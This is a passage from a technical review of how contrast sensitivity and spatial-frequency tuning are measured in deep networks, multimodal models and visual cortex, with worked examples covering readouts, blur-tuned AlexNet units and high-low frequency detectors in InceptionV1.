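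Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human*, used the angle between the two sets of activations:

difference = arccos(T · R / (|T| |R|)) / π

Here T and R are lists of all the activations for the test image and the blank reference image. This measure was chosen because it agreed best with human data among those tried. It is unaffected by changes in the overall strength of the activations. If a grating doubled every activation, the angle between T and R would be zero, whereas the average absolute change would be large.

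Cai and colleagues object that a readout trained to compare contrasts introduces its own bias. But a distance also involves a choice about how to combine units, since it counts each unit by how much its activation changes, whether or not later layers use it.

### Human-like curves in autoencoders and pretrained networks

An autoencoder that restores images outputs an image, so measuring its contrast sensitivity requires no readout or distance. Li and colleagues divided the contrast of the grating in the output by its contrast in the input. An input contrast of 0.2 and an output contrast of 0.15 would give 0.75. They were revisiting a proposal Atick and colleagues had made three decades earlier, that human sensitivity to different frequencies may result from the enhancement that retinal images need.

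The mathematics of restoration shows why this could produce a human-like curve. Let H be the fraction of a grating's contrast that remains after blurring, S the typical power of natural images at its frequency, and N the power of the noise. The linear filter that restores images with the smallest average squared error has a gain of

gain = H · S / (H² · S + N)

At low frequencies, blur removes little and the signal from natural images is strong. With H = 1 and S/N = 100, the gain is 0.99. At a middle frequency with H = 0.5 and S/N = 25, the filter compensates for the blur, and the gain rises to 1.72. At a high frequency with H = 0.1 and S/N = 1, most of what remains is noise, so the gain is only 0.10. This band-pass curve follows from the blur, the noise and the statistics of images, without reference to human observers.

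Li and colleagues found human-like curves in networks they trained to remove blur and noise, and the shallow networks came closest. However, they rescaled both the frequency and sensitivity axes to fit the human data, so their comparison tests only the shape of the curve. Their gratings had contrasts from 0.07 to 0.6, while people can detect contrasts below 0.01 at the frequencies they see best. The curves therefore describe how the networks transmit visible patterns, and calling them contrast sensitivity functions assumes that the same shape would hold near a detection threshold.

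Akbarinia and colleagues tested far more networks, 240 in all, which other researchers had already trained on various tasks. Like people, the networks had an inverted-U contrast sensitivity curve for light-and-dark gratings and two low-pass curves for coloured ones. The exact shape depended on the training task. Networks trained on low-level tasks, such as removing noise or reproducing their input, resembled people most, but human-like curves also appeared in networks trained to find edges or recognize objects.

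Depth had a less regular effect. A human-like curve appeared in every architecture, but in early layers of some and in intermediate or final layers of others. Finding a human-like CSF in one of several layers tested is a less specific result than it sounds, because the network had several chances to pass. A stricter test would choose the layer in advance or show that the same stage works across architectures.

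### A different result from vision foundation models

Cai and colleagues tested the image encoders of 45 foundation models, which are large networks trained on very big datasets for general use. The models included DINOv2, which learned from images alone; OpenCLIP, which learned from images with captions; SAM-2, which outlines objects; and the encoder that compresses images for the picture generator Stable Diffusion. As a reference, they tested ColorVideoVDP, an image-quality metric that explicitly models human vision.

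The human benchmark was *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024), a model that predicts human sensitivity from a pattern's colour, area, spatial and temporal frequency, luminance and distance from the centre of gaze. Human sensitivity depends on all of these, so there is no single human CSF to match. Cai and colleagues had to choose conditions that have no meaning for a network, such as a luminance of 100 candelas per square metre and a screen with 60 pixels per degree. They call the pixel density arbitrary. It affects where a network's peak falls in cycles per degree, as does the 6.4 degrees that Kong and colleagues assumed.

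They compared a uniform image with Gabor patches at contrasts down to 0.001. They gave the networks decimal pixel values because ordinary image files have only 256 brightness levels. With evenly spaced levels, a grating on mid-grey with a contrast below about 0.004 rounds to a uniform image, so no observer could show a sensitivity above about 250.

If a network detected contrast as people do, gratings at the human threshold would produce about the same small angle at every frequency. None of the foundation models showed this pattern. DINOv2 and the Stable Diffusion encoder were broadly band-pass, although the Stable Diffusion encoder lost far more sensitivity at low frequencies than people do. OpenCLIP and SAM-2 responded very inconsistently across frequencies. Responses to coloured patterns were even less regular, and the peak did not move towards lower frequencies as it does in people.

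The models came closer to human results on other tests. In contrast masking, a strong background pattern makes a second pattern harder to see, so the second pattern's threshold rises with the background's contrast. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP roughly reproduced the slope of this rise, and some of their variants matched or beat ColorVideoVDP. Both models also showed partial contrast constancy. As a possible explanation, Cai and colleagues suggest that photographs often contain patterns on top of other patterns but rarely contain barely visible patterns on uniform backgrounds. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the training images.

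### How much the methods could explain

Part of the conflict with Akbarinia and colleagues comes from different standards. They count an inverted U as a human characteristic, and Cai and colleagues also found band-pass curves in some models. But Cai and colleagues used a stricter score, which measures whether the angle rises steadily as contrast increases from half to twice the human threshold, and whether this relation is the same at every frequency. A network with an inverted U in the wrong place would score poorly. The results for coloured gratings are harder to reconcile, because Akbarinia and colleagues found the human low-pass shape and Cai and colleagues did not.

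The difference in readouts could account for most of the remaining disagreement. A linear readout can give large weights to a few units that vary smoothly with contrast and ignore thousands that don't, while the angle is computed from all the units. OpenCLIP's activations might therefore change irregularly as a whole but still contain an orderly contrast signal that a trained readout could find, in which case both studies' measurements could be correct.

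The stimuli may contribute to the irregularity. Many vision transformers use patches 14 pixels wide. At 60 pixels per degree, vertical stripes of 4.3 cycles per degree have exactly one cycle per patch, so every patch receives the stripes in the same phase. At slightly different frequencies, the phase changes from patch to patch. This could produce bumps in the curve close to the human peak, which Cai and colleagues put between 2 and 4 cycles per degree. The Nyquist limit for 60 pixels per degree is 30 cycles per degree, so 32, the highest frequency listed for most of their frequency tests, would alias to 28, but this affects only the high-frequency end of the curve. The stripes can't explain everything, though, because none of the models followed the human curve with band-limited noise either.

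Differences between the models are the least certain factor. Cai and colleagues found that alignment varied widely between variants of the same model, such as OpenCLIP, with no apparent relation to the variants' complexity or performance on other tasks. A comparison of two collections of networks could therefore find closer alignment in either one. Applying both a trained readout and the angle to the same layer of the same network, with the same gratings, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the readout.

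### Asking a multimodal model what it sees

Researchers can ask a network that produces language what it detects, without adding a readout. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) showed images to multimodal models, which accept both pictures and text, and asked questions such as "Is there a pattern on the image?" Each image contained noise restricted to a narrow band of frequencies, at one of 160 contrasts from 0 to 0.8. They worded each question in 25 ways and used ten noise images for every combination of frequency, contrast and wording.

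They then fitted a curve to the proportion of "yes" answers at each frequency:

P(c) = 1 − e^(−(c/α)^β)

α sets the contrast at which the proportion rises, and β sets how steeply it rises. The threshold, the contrast at which P reaches one half, is α · (ln 2)^(1/β). If α is 0.1 and β is 2, the threshold is 0.083 and the sensitivity is 12.

The researchers averaged each model's curves over the 25 wordings and compared the result with a human CSF that peaks around 4 to 6 cycles per degree. They used correlation to compare the shapes and root-mean-square error (RMSE) to compare the absolute sensitivities:

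| Model | Correlation with human CSF | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 0.86 | 131.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.84 | 131.6 |
| Magma-8B | 0.76 | 131.2 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.69 | 125.2 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.59 | 125.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.54 | 109.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.37 | 126.4 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 0.31 | 130.6 |

No model did well on both measures. The two with the most human-like shapes also had the largest errors. Seven of the eight errors lie between 125 and 132, whatever the correlation, probably because these models were far less sensitive than people over most of the range. A model that detected nothing would have an error equal to the root-mean-square height of the human curve, and several models may be close to that figure. Size had no consistent effect. The smaller Qwen model had a much higher correlation than the larger one, but of the two InternVL2.5 models, the larger had the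 higher correlation.

Changing the wording of the question changed the models' answers even when the images stayed the same. The researchers measured how often a model's answers to the 25 questions agreed at a given contrast and frequency. The InternVL2.5 models depended most on wording, and LLaVA-1.5-7B was more stable. Some of the questions arguably differ in meaning, so a model might reasonably answer "no" to "Is there a design on the image?" and "yes" to "Is there a noise on the image?" for the same picture.

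Two wordings of a question can produce very different CSFs even when a model's answers to them mostly agree. Suppose the model's threshold is 0.05 with one wording and 0.10 with the other. Its answers differ at only about ten of the 160 contrasts, or 6 per cent, but its sensitivity falls from 20 to 10. Consistent answers also do not show that a model detects anything, since a model that answered "yes" to every question would be perfectly consistent.

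A yes-or-no question also mixes detection with the tendency to answer "yes". The fitted formula gives P(0) = 0, which is correct only if the model never reports a pattern in a blank image. A model that answered "yes" to 40 per cent of blank images would need very little contrast to reach 50 per cent, and would look highly sensitive. The two-image method avoids this problem because one of the choices is always a blank image.

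Hernández-Cámara and colleagues' method replaces the experimenter's trained classifier and distance measure with the language part of the model, so the wording of the question helps determine what the readout detects. They argue that this removes the arbitrary readouts of earlier work, but a low sensitivity could mean either that the image encoder lost the pattern or that the language model did not describe what the encoder had preserved. They did connect the CSF to behaviour in two models, InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B, whose classification accuracy fell most when the researchers disturbed frequencies near its peak.

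### Two readouts for the same images

Reith and Wandell (2019) provide the clearest measurement of a readout's effect. In *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not*, they simulated a camera that photographed either a grating or a uniform field. Each pixel captured about 300 photons on average, with random variation as in a real camera. This noise limits how well any observer can detect the grating. An ideal observer that knows the grating and the noise statistics exactly reaches that limit by choosing whichever image is more probable given the photon counts.

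The researchers compared the ideal observer with a ResNet-18 and a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that finds the widest margin between two classes. They trained both on the simulated images and measured performance with

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

where Z converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution. An observer who reports the grating in 77 per cent of the images that contain it and in 23 per cent of those that don't has a d′ of about 1.5. The threshold was the contrast at which d′ reached 1.5.

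Averaged across spatial frequencies, the ResNet-18's sensitivity was 2.86 per cent below the ideal observer's, so it needed about 3 per cent more contrast to detect a grating. The SVM's sensitivity was 63.39 per cent below the ideal observer's, so it needed about 2.7 times as much contrast. If we treat the camera image as the representation and each classifier as a readout, the same representation has two very different CSFs.

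It might seem that the SVM failed because the task requires a nonlinear readout, but the ideal rule is linear. Let nᵢ be the photon count at pixel i, with expected values of aᵢ for the uniform field and bᵢ for the grating. The ideal observer computes

Σ nᵢ · ln(bᵢ / aᵢ)

and reports a grating if the total exceeds a fixed value. A linear SVM can compute the same kind of weighted sum. The SVM's shortfall must therefore come from how it learned its weights. It had 10,000 training images of 238 by 238 pixels, or 56,644 pixels each. With more pixels than images, a linear rule can usually separate the training images perfectly by fitting their noise, and such a rule performs worse on new images.

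Linear readouts on frozen networks could have the same problem. If a readout detects a low-contrast grating, the activations must contain information about it, but a readout can also fail when that information is present. A dip in a network's CSF could mean that the readout had too little training, or the wrong training images, to find the signal at that frequency.

The other studies used frozen networks, but Reith and Wandell trained a separate ResNet-18 from random weights for each grating at each contrast. The ResNet-18 CSF therefore combines results from many networks, which need not have any units in common. Detection was near-ideal for gratings, but not for all patterns. For faces, the ResNet-18 was 5.87 per cent below the ideal observer, but for a group of irregular textures the ideal observer was about three times as sensitive, and the ResNet-18 did no better than the SVM.

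### Different units with the same CSF

Even with a fixed rule for combining units, a CSF does not determine their tuning. Suppose that a faint grating of contrast c changes the activation of unit i by c · gᵢ(f), where gᵢ(f) is the unit's gain at frequency f, and that detection occurs when the distance between the activations for the grating and for a blank image reaches D. With ordinary straight-line distance, the sensitivity is

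sensitivity(f) = √(Σ gᵢ(f)²) / D

The sum contains only the total of the squared gains at each frequency, so it doesn't matter how that total is divided among the units. Each set of units below has the same CSF at three frequencies:

| Units | Gains at coarse, medium and fine frequencies |
|---|---|
| One broad unit | (3, 5, 4) |
| Three narrow units | (3, 0, 0), (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 4) |
| Two overlapping units | (3, 4, 0) and (0, 3, 4) |
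| Fifty narrow units, each with a gain of 1 | 9 prefer coarse, 25 medium and 16 fine |

With D = 0.1, the sensitivities are 30, 50 and 40 in every case. Only the single broad unit has a tuning curve with the shape of the CSF. In the set of fifty, the peak exists because more units prefer the medium frequency, the explanation De Valois and colleagues favoured for the macaque.

If a linear readout gives equal weights to the three narrow units, their sensitivities are again in the ratio 3 : 5 : 4. Weights of 5, 3 and 3.75 would make the three weighted sensitivities equal and the CSF flat. A readout can also produce a peak that no unit has. For example, subtracting a unit with gains of (4, 1, 0) from one with gains of (5, 5, 2) leaves (1, 4, 2), which is band-pass, although both units are low-pass.

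Actual networks show the same ambiguity. Li and colleagues found that autoencoders with different designs could match the human CSF about equally well. Brain researchers also treat the curve as a property of many cells together. Roelofzen, Daghlian and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling neural contrast sensitivity functions in human visual cortex*, used brain scans to estimate a neural CSF, which they define as a neural population's response to contrast at each spatial frequency. Akbarinia and colleagues suggest that the human curve may arise from pooling over neurons at all levels of the visual system.

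They also conclude that deep networks "model the human CSF faithfully", but this means only that the curves match. Jacovi and Goldberg's sense of "faithful" would require evidence that the network and the visual system reach their answers in the same way, which a matching curve can't provide. In an extreme case, Reith and Wandell's ideal observer had a CSF within 3 per cent of the ResNet-18's on average, although it is a formula for comparing probabilities and has no trained units.

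## Checking simple-stimulus tuning against natural images

Researchers usually measure a unit's tuning with simple stimuli to learn how it responds to photographs, the images most vision networks process in use. Unless the unit is linear, its tuning may not predict those responses. One of the most detailed tests of such a prediction in a network used blurred shapes instead of gratings. Blurring removes an image's high spatial frequencies, so a curve of response against blur is loosely related to a spatial-frequency tuning curve.

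### Blur tuning in AlexNet

The blur test came from *Joint coding of shape and blur in area V4* (Oleskiw, Nowack and Pasupathy, 2018), which reported that neurons in macaque V4, a mid-level visual area, were tuned both for an object's shape and for the blur of its boundary. Nobody knew which parts of natural scenes would drive these neurons, because an experimenter can show an awake monkey only a limited number of images. Entezari and Bair therefore gave the same test to AlexNet in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity* (bioRxiv preprint, December 2019).

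They drew 51 simple shapes at up to eight rotations each, which made 362 images, and blurred every image at seven levels, with standard deviations of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels. For each unit, they found the blur level that produced the largest response to any shape. In Conv2, AlexNet's second convolutional layer, 62 per cent of the 256 units responded most to an unblurred shape, 10 per cent to a shape at the maximum blur and 28 per cent to a shape at a level in between.

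An intermediate peak turned out to be weak evidence. When the researchers looked at photographs that drove these units, many of the units had no apparent connection with blur. They therefore set two criteria:

- **Lax:** the largest response comes at an intermediate blur level, and the mean response over the 362 shapes is higher at that level than at either extreme.
- **Strict:** the mean response at that level is also higher than every individual response at either extreme.

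In Conv2, 28 units met the lax criterion, and seven of those met the strict one.

The researchers then tested the units on 50,000 photographs. Conv2 applies each filter at 27 × 27 positions, so each unit responded to about 36.5 million image patches. For each unit, they examined the ten patches with the highest responses and the ten with the lowest, along with a visualization that traces a response back through the weights to the parts of the patch that produced it.

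Five of the seven strict units preferred regions that were out of focus throughout. The sixth often preferred smooth gradients of shading, such as light falling on a rounded surface. The seventh responded to a boundary between a blurred or blank region at the lower left and fine texture at the upper right. The patches that suppressed it most had the opposite arrangement. Entezari and Bair call such units blur-contrast boundary units. Such units resemble the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, another image-classification network.

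The researchers inspected all 256 units and judged 36 to be mainly boundary units and another 16 to be partly so. Of the 28 units whose blur curves met the lax criterion, six were of other kinds, so at most 22 of the 36 met it and at least 14 were missed. The true number missed is probably higher, since the preprint names only five boundary units that passed.

### Why the blur curves missed boundary units

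A boundary unit prefers sharp detail in one part of its receptive field and blur in another, but the test blurred the whole image equally. Suppose that S₁ is the amount of fine detail in the half where the unit prefers sharpness, S₂ is the amount in the other half, and a is the strength of the suppression:

R = S₁ − a · S₂

Blurring the whole image multiplies S₁ and S₂ by the same factor g, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the blur increases. The response becomes

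R = g · (S₁ − a · S₂)

For any shape, the response therefore shrinks steadily towards zero as blur increases. The largest response comes from an unblurred shape with most of its edges in the first half, so the unit appears to respond best to sharp images. A unit with no suppression would have a similar curve. The response ranges of two boundary units that failed the criteria fit this account, since any blur generally reduced their responses. The boundary units that passed may have had some additional tuning to moderate blur, for example because the finest detail, which blur removes first, suppressed their responses.

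A full-field grating has the same limitation, because its stripes are the same width on both sides of the receptive field. Entezari and Bair conclude that finding these units reliably requires artificial stimuli with boundaries between sharp and blurred regions.

The shapes also lacked colour. One Conv2 unit responded negatively to all of them until the maximum blur, when they had almost disappeared and its response rose to about zero. Its curve therefore peaked at the maximum blur, but in the photographs it responded most strongly to a boundary between a greenish region and a reddish one.

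### Limits of inspection by eye

The count of 36 boundary units is also uncertain because the researchers classified the units by eye. They call the judgement subjective and suggest comparing the power at low and high spatial frequencies in preferred and suppressive patches. For boundary units, this comparison would have to treat each side of the patch separately.

The judgements are harder to assess in AlexNet's last layer, where each unit stands for one of 1,000 categories. Here too, 36 units met the strict criterion, and the researchers judged that the preferred images of all 36 were related to blur. But they counted rounded objects such as apples, furry ones such as sheepdogs, objects photographed in depth such as steam locomotives, and lights with glare as related to blur. Many of the other 964 categories might fit such a broad definition, and the preprint gives no count for them.

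Twenty patches out of 36.5 million also show only a unit's extreme responses. They can reveal a preference nobody thought to test, but they don't show how well a description predicts the unit's response to an ordinary patch.

### A good fit to shapes with the wrong feature

Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, had already shown the unblurred shapes to AlexNet. They analysed 22,096 units, aiming to study each as an electrophysiologist would study a neuron. They described the responses with a model from V4 research that multiplies two tuning curves, one for the curvature of a shape's boundary and one for the position of that curvature around the shape's centre.

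The model fitted Conv2 unit 113 well, with a correlation of 0.78 between predicted and actual responses. According to the fit, the unit preferred shapes with a sharp point at the upper left. But in photographs, it responded most to lines at one orientation, whether or not they belonged to a corner. The pointed shapes had long edges at that orientation, so a model based on the wrong feature could still accurately predict the unit's responses to the shapes.

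Moving the same shapes also cast doubt on the description. When the researchers shifted them 13 pixels to the left, the unit's overall response stayed at 87 per cent of its maximum, but its preferences among the shapes were almost uncorrelated with those at the centre. A detector of pointed corners should have kept the same preferences. More varied simple stimuli can therefore show that a description is wrong before anyone tests it on photographs.

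In the third to fifth layers, the photographs matched the shape tuning more often. One unit responded to upward-pointing tops, particularly wolf ears and steeples. In later layers, shape seemed to be only one of several relevant properties. For the ten last-layer units that best matched V4 neurons, the best photograph produced a response more than eight times as strong, on average, as the best shape did. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* suggests something similar for real neurons, whose selectivity for simple visual properties may result from the goal of recognizing objects.

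Comparisons between responses to shapes and photographs depend on the number of images used. Entezari and Bair found that the maximum response to shapes was just over a third of the maximum response to photographs in the largely achromatic half of Conv2, and less than a tenth in the last two layers. But they compared 2,534 shape images with millions of photograph patches, and a larger sample is likely to contain a higher maximum. When Pospisil and colleagues compared 362 shapes with 362 photographs, the shapes produced a similar or wider range of responses throughout the convolutional layers, but between a third and a half of the range for photographs in the later, fully connected layers.

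### From photographs to gratings in the cat

The opposite test is to fit a model to natural-image responses and use it to predict a grating curve. Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex* for neurons in areas 17 and 18 of the cat's visual cortex. They fitted each neuron's model using its responses to 7,500 natural images and none of its responses to gratings.

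The model slides one filter over the image, passes each output through a rectifier, sums the results under a Gaussian window and applies a power law to the sum. The rectifier leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative values by a fitted number, α. If α is 1, the rectifier has no effect and the model reduces to one linear filter with a nonlinear output, the usual description of a simple cell. If α is 0, the model sums rectified outputs from neighbouring positions, as in a common description of complex cells.

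Across 39 neurons, the models accounted for an average of 58.2 per cent of the variance in the measured spatial-frequency curves. The average was 64.1 per cent for the 21 neurons in area 17 and 51.3 per cent for the 18 in area 18, and it did not depend on whether a neuron was more like a simple or a complex cell. Phase sensitivity was also consistent between stimulus types, with a correlation of 0.84 in 29 neurons between the values of α fitted to natural images and the F1/F0 ratios measured with gratings.

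So in early visual cortex, responses to photographs contain a good deal of information about frequency tuning, though far from all of it. The 58.2 per cent figure is a squared correlation, which ignores errors in a curve's overall height and baseline. Smooth curves with one peak also tend to resemble one another, so a curve from a different neuron might score well above zero. However, noise in the measured curves lowers the score, and the researchers corrected for noise only in their tests on natural images.

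This result does not show that a tuning curve would predict responses to photographs equally well. Each fitted model had 855 or 1,583 parameters, nearly all in a filter that included phase and timing. A frequency tuning curve can be computed from such a filter but does not contain enough information to recover it. Transfer is therefore likely to be easier from photographs to gratings than from gratings to photographs, which is the direction users of tuning curves need. The model's single repeated filter also suits early visual cortex better than it would suit a unit deep in a network.

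### The debate over artificial and natural stimuli

Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether experiments should start with simple or natural stimuli, and two articles in the December 2005 issue of *Nature Neuroscience* took opposite sides. Felsen and Dan (2005) argued in *A natural approach to studying vision* that natural stimuli are vital. Most ideas about sensory processing had come from experiments using simple stimuli with a few adjustable properties, and a growing number of researchers doubted that such stimuli alone could explain how animals perform real-life tasks.

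Olshausen and Field had made a stronger criticism earlier that year in *How close are we to understanding V1?*, arguing that standard experiments had explained only a small part of what V1 does. Olshausen's slides in *What the other 85% of V1 is doing* plot the proportion of cells studied against the proportion of variance explained. The product of the two is the share explained overall, so if researchers had characterized 40 per cent of cells and could explain 40 per cent of the variance in those cells' responses, they would have explained only 16 per cent. The slides give a correlation of 0.362 for one example neuron's responses to natural images, and Olshausen concludes that receptive-field models predict V1 responses poorly.

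Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, replied that the predictions were poor because the models were inadequate. Researchers had mostly fitted versions of an old model with one or two filters and a threshold. Experiments had since added several mechanisms to that model, including gain controls, adaptation to contrast and suppression from outside the receptive field. Those experiments all used artificial stimuli such as bars and gratings, not natural images. The old model's failure therefore didn't show that experiments with gratings had missed anything.

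Rust and Movshon also argued that natural images make poor probes because their features occur together. If fine texture usually appears beside sharp edges, a neuron that responds only to edges will seem to respond to texture too. An experimenter can correct for such correlations only by assuming something about the neuron's computation, which is what the experiment was meant to discover. They proposed building models with artificial stimuli and testing them with natural images, but made an exception for exploring higher brain areas whose circuitry is unknown.

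Defenders of natural stimuli can answer that nobody had tested the improved model properly. Rust and Movshon wrote that no natural-image response had been shown to contradict it, but conceded that nobody could yet fit the whole model to an individual cell. Simple stimuli can also reveal only the interactions the experimenter thought to include, as the boundary units in AlexNet illustrate. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* later gave this side some support, finding that models with filters of complex shapes predicted macaque V1 responses much better than models with standard Gabor filters.

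The two sides disagree less about the final test. Rust and Movshon accept that responses to natural scenes will always be the standard for judging a model. *Do we know what the early visual system does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005), a review that Dan, Olshausen and Rust all helped write, also made prediction the test of understanding.

Researchers have less reason to choose between artificial stimuli and photographs when studying networks, because they can easily run thousands of each. Pospisil and colleagues think their results support using artificial stimuli, which often revealed something important about a unit even when they varied only a few of the properties it responded to. That seems right for the middle layers, but unit 113 shows why photographs were still necessary. Entezari and Bair used photographs to find an unexpected kind of unit and then called for artificial stimuli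 designed to measure it, much as Rust and Movshon recommend for poorly understood areas.

### Predicting held-out responses

Predicting a unit's responses to photographs not used in the analysis is a more systematic check than inspecting the image patches that activate it most. The grating surveys by Kong and colleagues and by Jang and Tong did not report this check, but it requires little beyond the measurements they already had.

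1. Collect the unit's responses to a random sample of photographs. Set some photographs aside for testing, and keep all the patches from one photograph in the same group.
2. For each patch, compute the power P(f) at each spatial frequency within the unit's receptive field, and weight it by the tuning curve T(f): prediction = Σ T(f)² · P(f). (For a unit whose response already grows with the square of contrast, use T(f) without squaring it.)
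3. Use the first group of photographs to fit a scale, an offset and, if necessary, a simple output nonlinearity.
4. Measure how much of the variance in the held-out responses the prediction accounts for, and compare it with a baseline that uses the total power in each patch and ignores the curve.

The baseline is necessary because patches with a lot of fine detail often have a lot of coarser detail too. Suppose a unit measures the energy in a fine band exactly, and across patches that energy has a correlation of 0.8 with the energy in a coarser band. A researcher who mistakenly assigned the unit a tuning curve for the coarser band would still explain 64 per cent of the variance in its responses.

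The two-band units described earlier, with the response E(f₁) + k · E(f₁) · E(f₂), show how the check works. All three have the same tuning curve, so the curve predicts E(f₁) for each. If the two energies vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the shares of variance accounted for are:

| Value of k | Tuning curve | Total power |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 43% | 0% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 87% | 77% |

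For k = 1, the tuning curve explains 87 per cent of the variance, but total power, the baseline, explains nearly as much, at 77 per cent. The curve therefore cuts the unexplained variance by 43 per cent, from 23 to 13 per cent. For k = −1, the curve's raw score is much lower, but it also cuts the baseline's unexplained variance by 43 per cent. The curve removes all of the baseline's error only for k = 0.

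A second useful comparison is with a model fitted directly to the natural-image responses. Nguyen and colleagues compared their full model with a version in which α was fixed at 1. The full model did better for complex cells and about equally well for simple cells. If a fitted single-filter model predicts a network unit well and the tuning curve does not, the curve probably omits information that the filter contains, such as phase. If both predict poorly, describing the unit probably requires a more complicated model.

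For neurons, noise accounts for part of any shortfall in prediction accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues estimated that part by using a neuron's response on one presentation to predict its average response on the other 19. A frozen network's responses don't have this noise, so the prediction itself accounts for the whole shortfall.

An even simpler test for units that are insensitive to phase is to rotate a patch by 180 degrees. This leaves the power at every frequency and orientation unchanged, so any prediction from a tuning curve stays the same, but a boundary unit's response can change completely because the sharp and blurred sides swap places. Patches that drive the unit strongly should also supplement the random sample, because a feature that appears in one patch in 10,000 will probably be missing from a sample of 1,000, even if it is what the unit responds to most.

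### Finding tuning dimensions from data

All of these checks start with a property the experimenter chose, such as frequency or blur. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), Dey, Taylor and colleagues instead looked for the properties in the activations. They ran a million photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activity of all the channels in a layer at one random position per photograph. They used statistical methods to find the main directions in which the activity varied, then generated images for a series of points along each direction. If the stripes in the images became steadily finer, for example, they interpreted the direction as spatial frequency.

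The researchers first tested the approach on an artificial set of Gabor filters that differed in frequency, orientation and phase. Independent component analysis, which finds statistically independent directions, recovered all three properties. Principal component analysis, which requires the directions to be at right angles, missed orientation, and two other methods recovered none. In the first two layers of InceptionV1, independent component analysis recovered every property they had expected, including frequency, orientation, phase and several colour contrasts.

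These directions describe a group of units, so an experimenter would still have to measure how each unit's response varies along them. Interpreting the directions is also subjective. Dey and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, since people are more likely to notice a change they expect, and the researchers' own expectations for InceptionV1 came from an earlier catalogue of its units. They had no numerical test of whether an interpretation was correct. They expected results in deeper layers to be much harder to evaluate because there was no clear list of properties to look for.

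## High-low frequency detectors: tuning curves combined with weights

A unit can be highly selective for spatial frequency and still have a flat tuning curve. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes 15 units that come close to this. They are in mixed3a, a layer about a third of the way through InceptionV1, the network that Jang and Tong's survey calls GoogLeNet. Each unit responds to fine detail on one side of its receptive field and coarse structure on the other. The researchers studied the units using tuning curves, optimized images, photographs and the network's weights.

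### Why a standard curve misses the units

Suppose that fine detail excites a unit by +1 on the left of its receptive field and inhibits it by −1 on the right, and that coarse structure does the reverse. If F and C are the amounts of fine and coarse structure in each half, the response is

R = max(0, F(left) − F(right) − C(left) + C(right))

| Left half | Right half | Total before rectification | Response |
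|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Fine | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse | Coarse | 0 | 0 |
| Fine | Coarse | 2 | 2 |
| Coarse | Fine | −2 | 0 |
| Fine | Blank | 1 | 1 |

A full-field grating has the same stripes on both sides, so the excitation and inhibition cancel and the tuning curve is zero at every frequency. The same happens with a Gabor patch centred on the receptive field. Kong and colleagues discarded units with completely flat curves, so they would have excluded this unit from their survey. Uniform blurring fails to reveal the boundary units in AlexNet for much the same reason.

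In a trained network the weights rarely balance exactly, which can make the result misleading. If both weights on the right have a strength of 0.9 instead of 1, a full-field fine grating gives a response of 0.1 and a coarse one still gives zero. A survey would record that the unit prefers fine stripes, even though 0.1 is only about 5 per cent of its response to fine stripes beside coarse ones (1.9).

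### From optimized images to two-part stimuli

Schubert and colleagues began with feature visualization, in which an algorithm starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase one unit's activation. The images had a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. They then generated batches of images for the same unit while rewarding differences between the images. The contrast in frequency remained in every image, so they were reasonably confident that the units were not also sensitive to something else.

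Next, the researchers looked for the ImageNet photographs that activated the units most. Many showed a textured object in focus against a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone or the feathers on a hummingbird's head. Others had a change in frequency without an object boundary, so they concluded that the units were not simply boundary detectors.

For the tuning curves, they drew images split in two, with one half finely patterned and the other coarsely. They varied two properties, the orientation of the dividing line and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and the family as a whole covered all 360 degrees. (The range is 360 degrees and not the 180 of an ordinary grating, because turning the image halfway round swaps the fine and coarse sides.)

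These curves avoid the cancellation, but the researchers chose the stimuli after seeing the optimized images, and that risks confirming a guess. Every image in the set contains the boundary they expected to matter. Consider a simpler unit that receives no input about coarse structure:

R = max(0, F(left) − F(right))

The simpler unit also responds to fine stripes on the left with coarse ones on the right, and stops responding when the image is rotated 180°. Its orientation curve could look the same as the first unit's, even though "fine on one side and not on the other" describes it better than "fine on one side and coarse on the other". Replacing the coarse half with a blank would distinguish the two units, because the first unit's response would fall by half while the simpler unit's would stay the same.

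The two-part stimuli were also not designed to test colour. The optimized images had green and magenta on the high-frequency side, and the researchers suspect that some of the earlier units respond slightly to those colours. They report no results for other mixed3a units shown the same stimuli, so it is hard to say how unusual the 15 responses are.

The photographs give some protection against a wrong guess, because nobody designed them to contain frequency boundaries. But like the AlexNet patches, they show only extreme responses, and people judged by eye what they had in common.

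### Factoring the incoming weights

A unit could acquire its preference for one orientation in at least two ways. It might combine earlier units that already detect oriented frequency boundaries, or earlier units with no preferred orientation might excite it, fine-texture units on one side and coarse-texture units on the other. Both circuits could produce the same tuning curve, so the researchers examined the weights.

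Most of the strong weights from the preceding layer, conv2d2, to one of the detectors fell into two groups. Some earlier units excited the detector on the left and inhibited it on the right, and others did the opposite. The same two groups of earlier units appeared for all the detectors, in different spatial arrangements.

To check the grouping, they used a form of non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of weights with a few simpler patterns. If W(x, i) is the weight from earlier unit i at position x, the approximation for one detector is

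W(x, i) ≈ s₁(x) · c₁(i) + s₂(x) · c₂(i)

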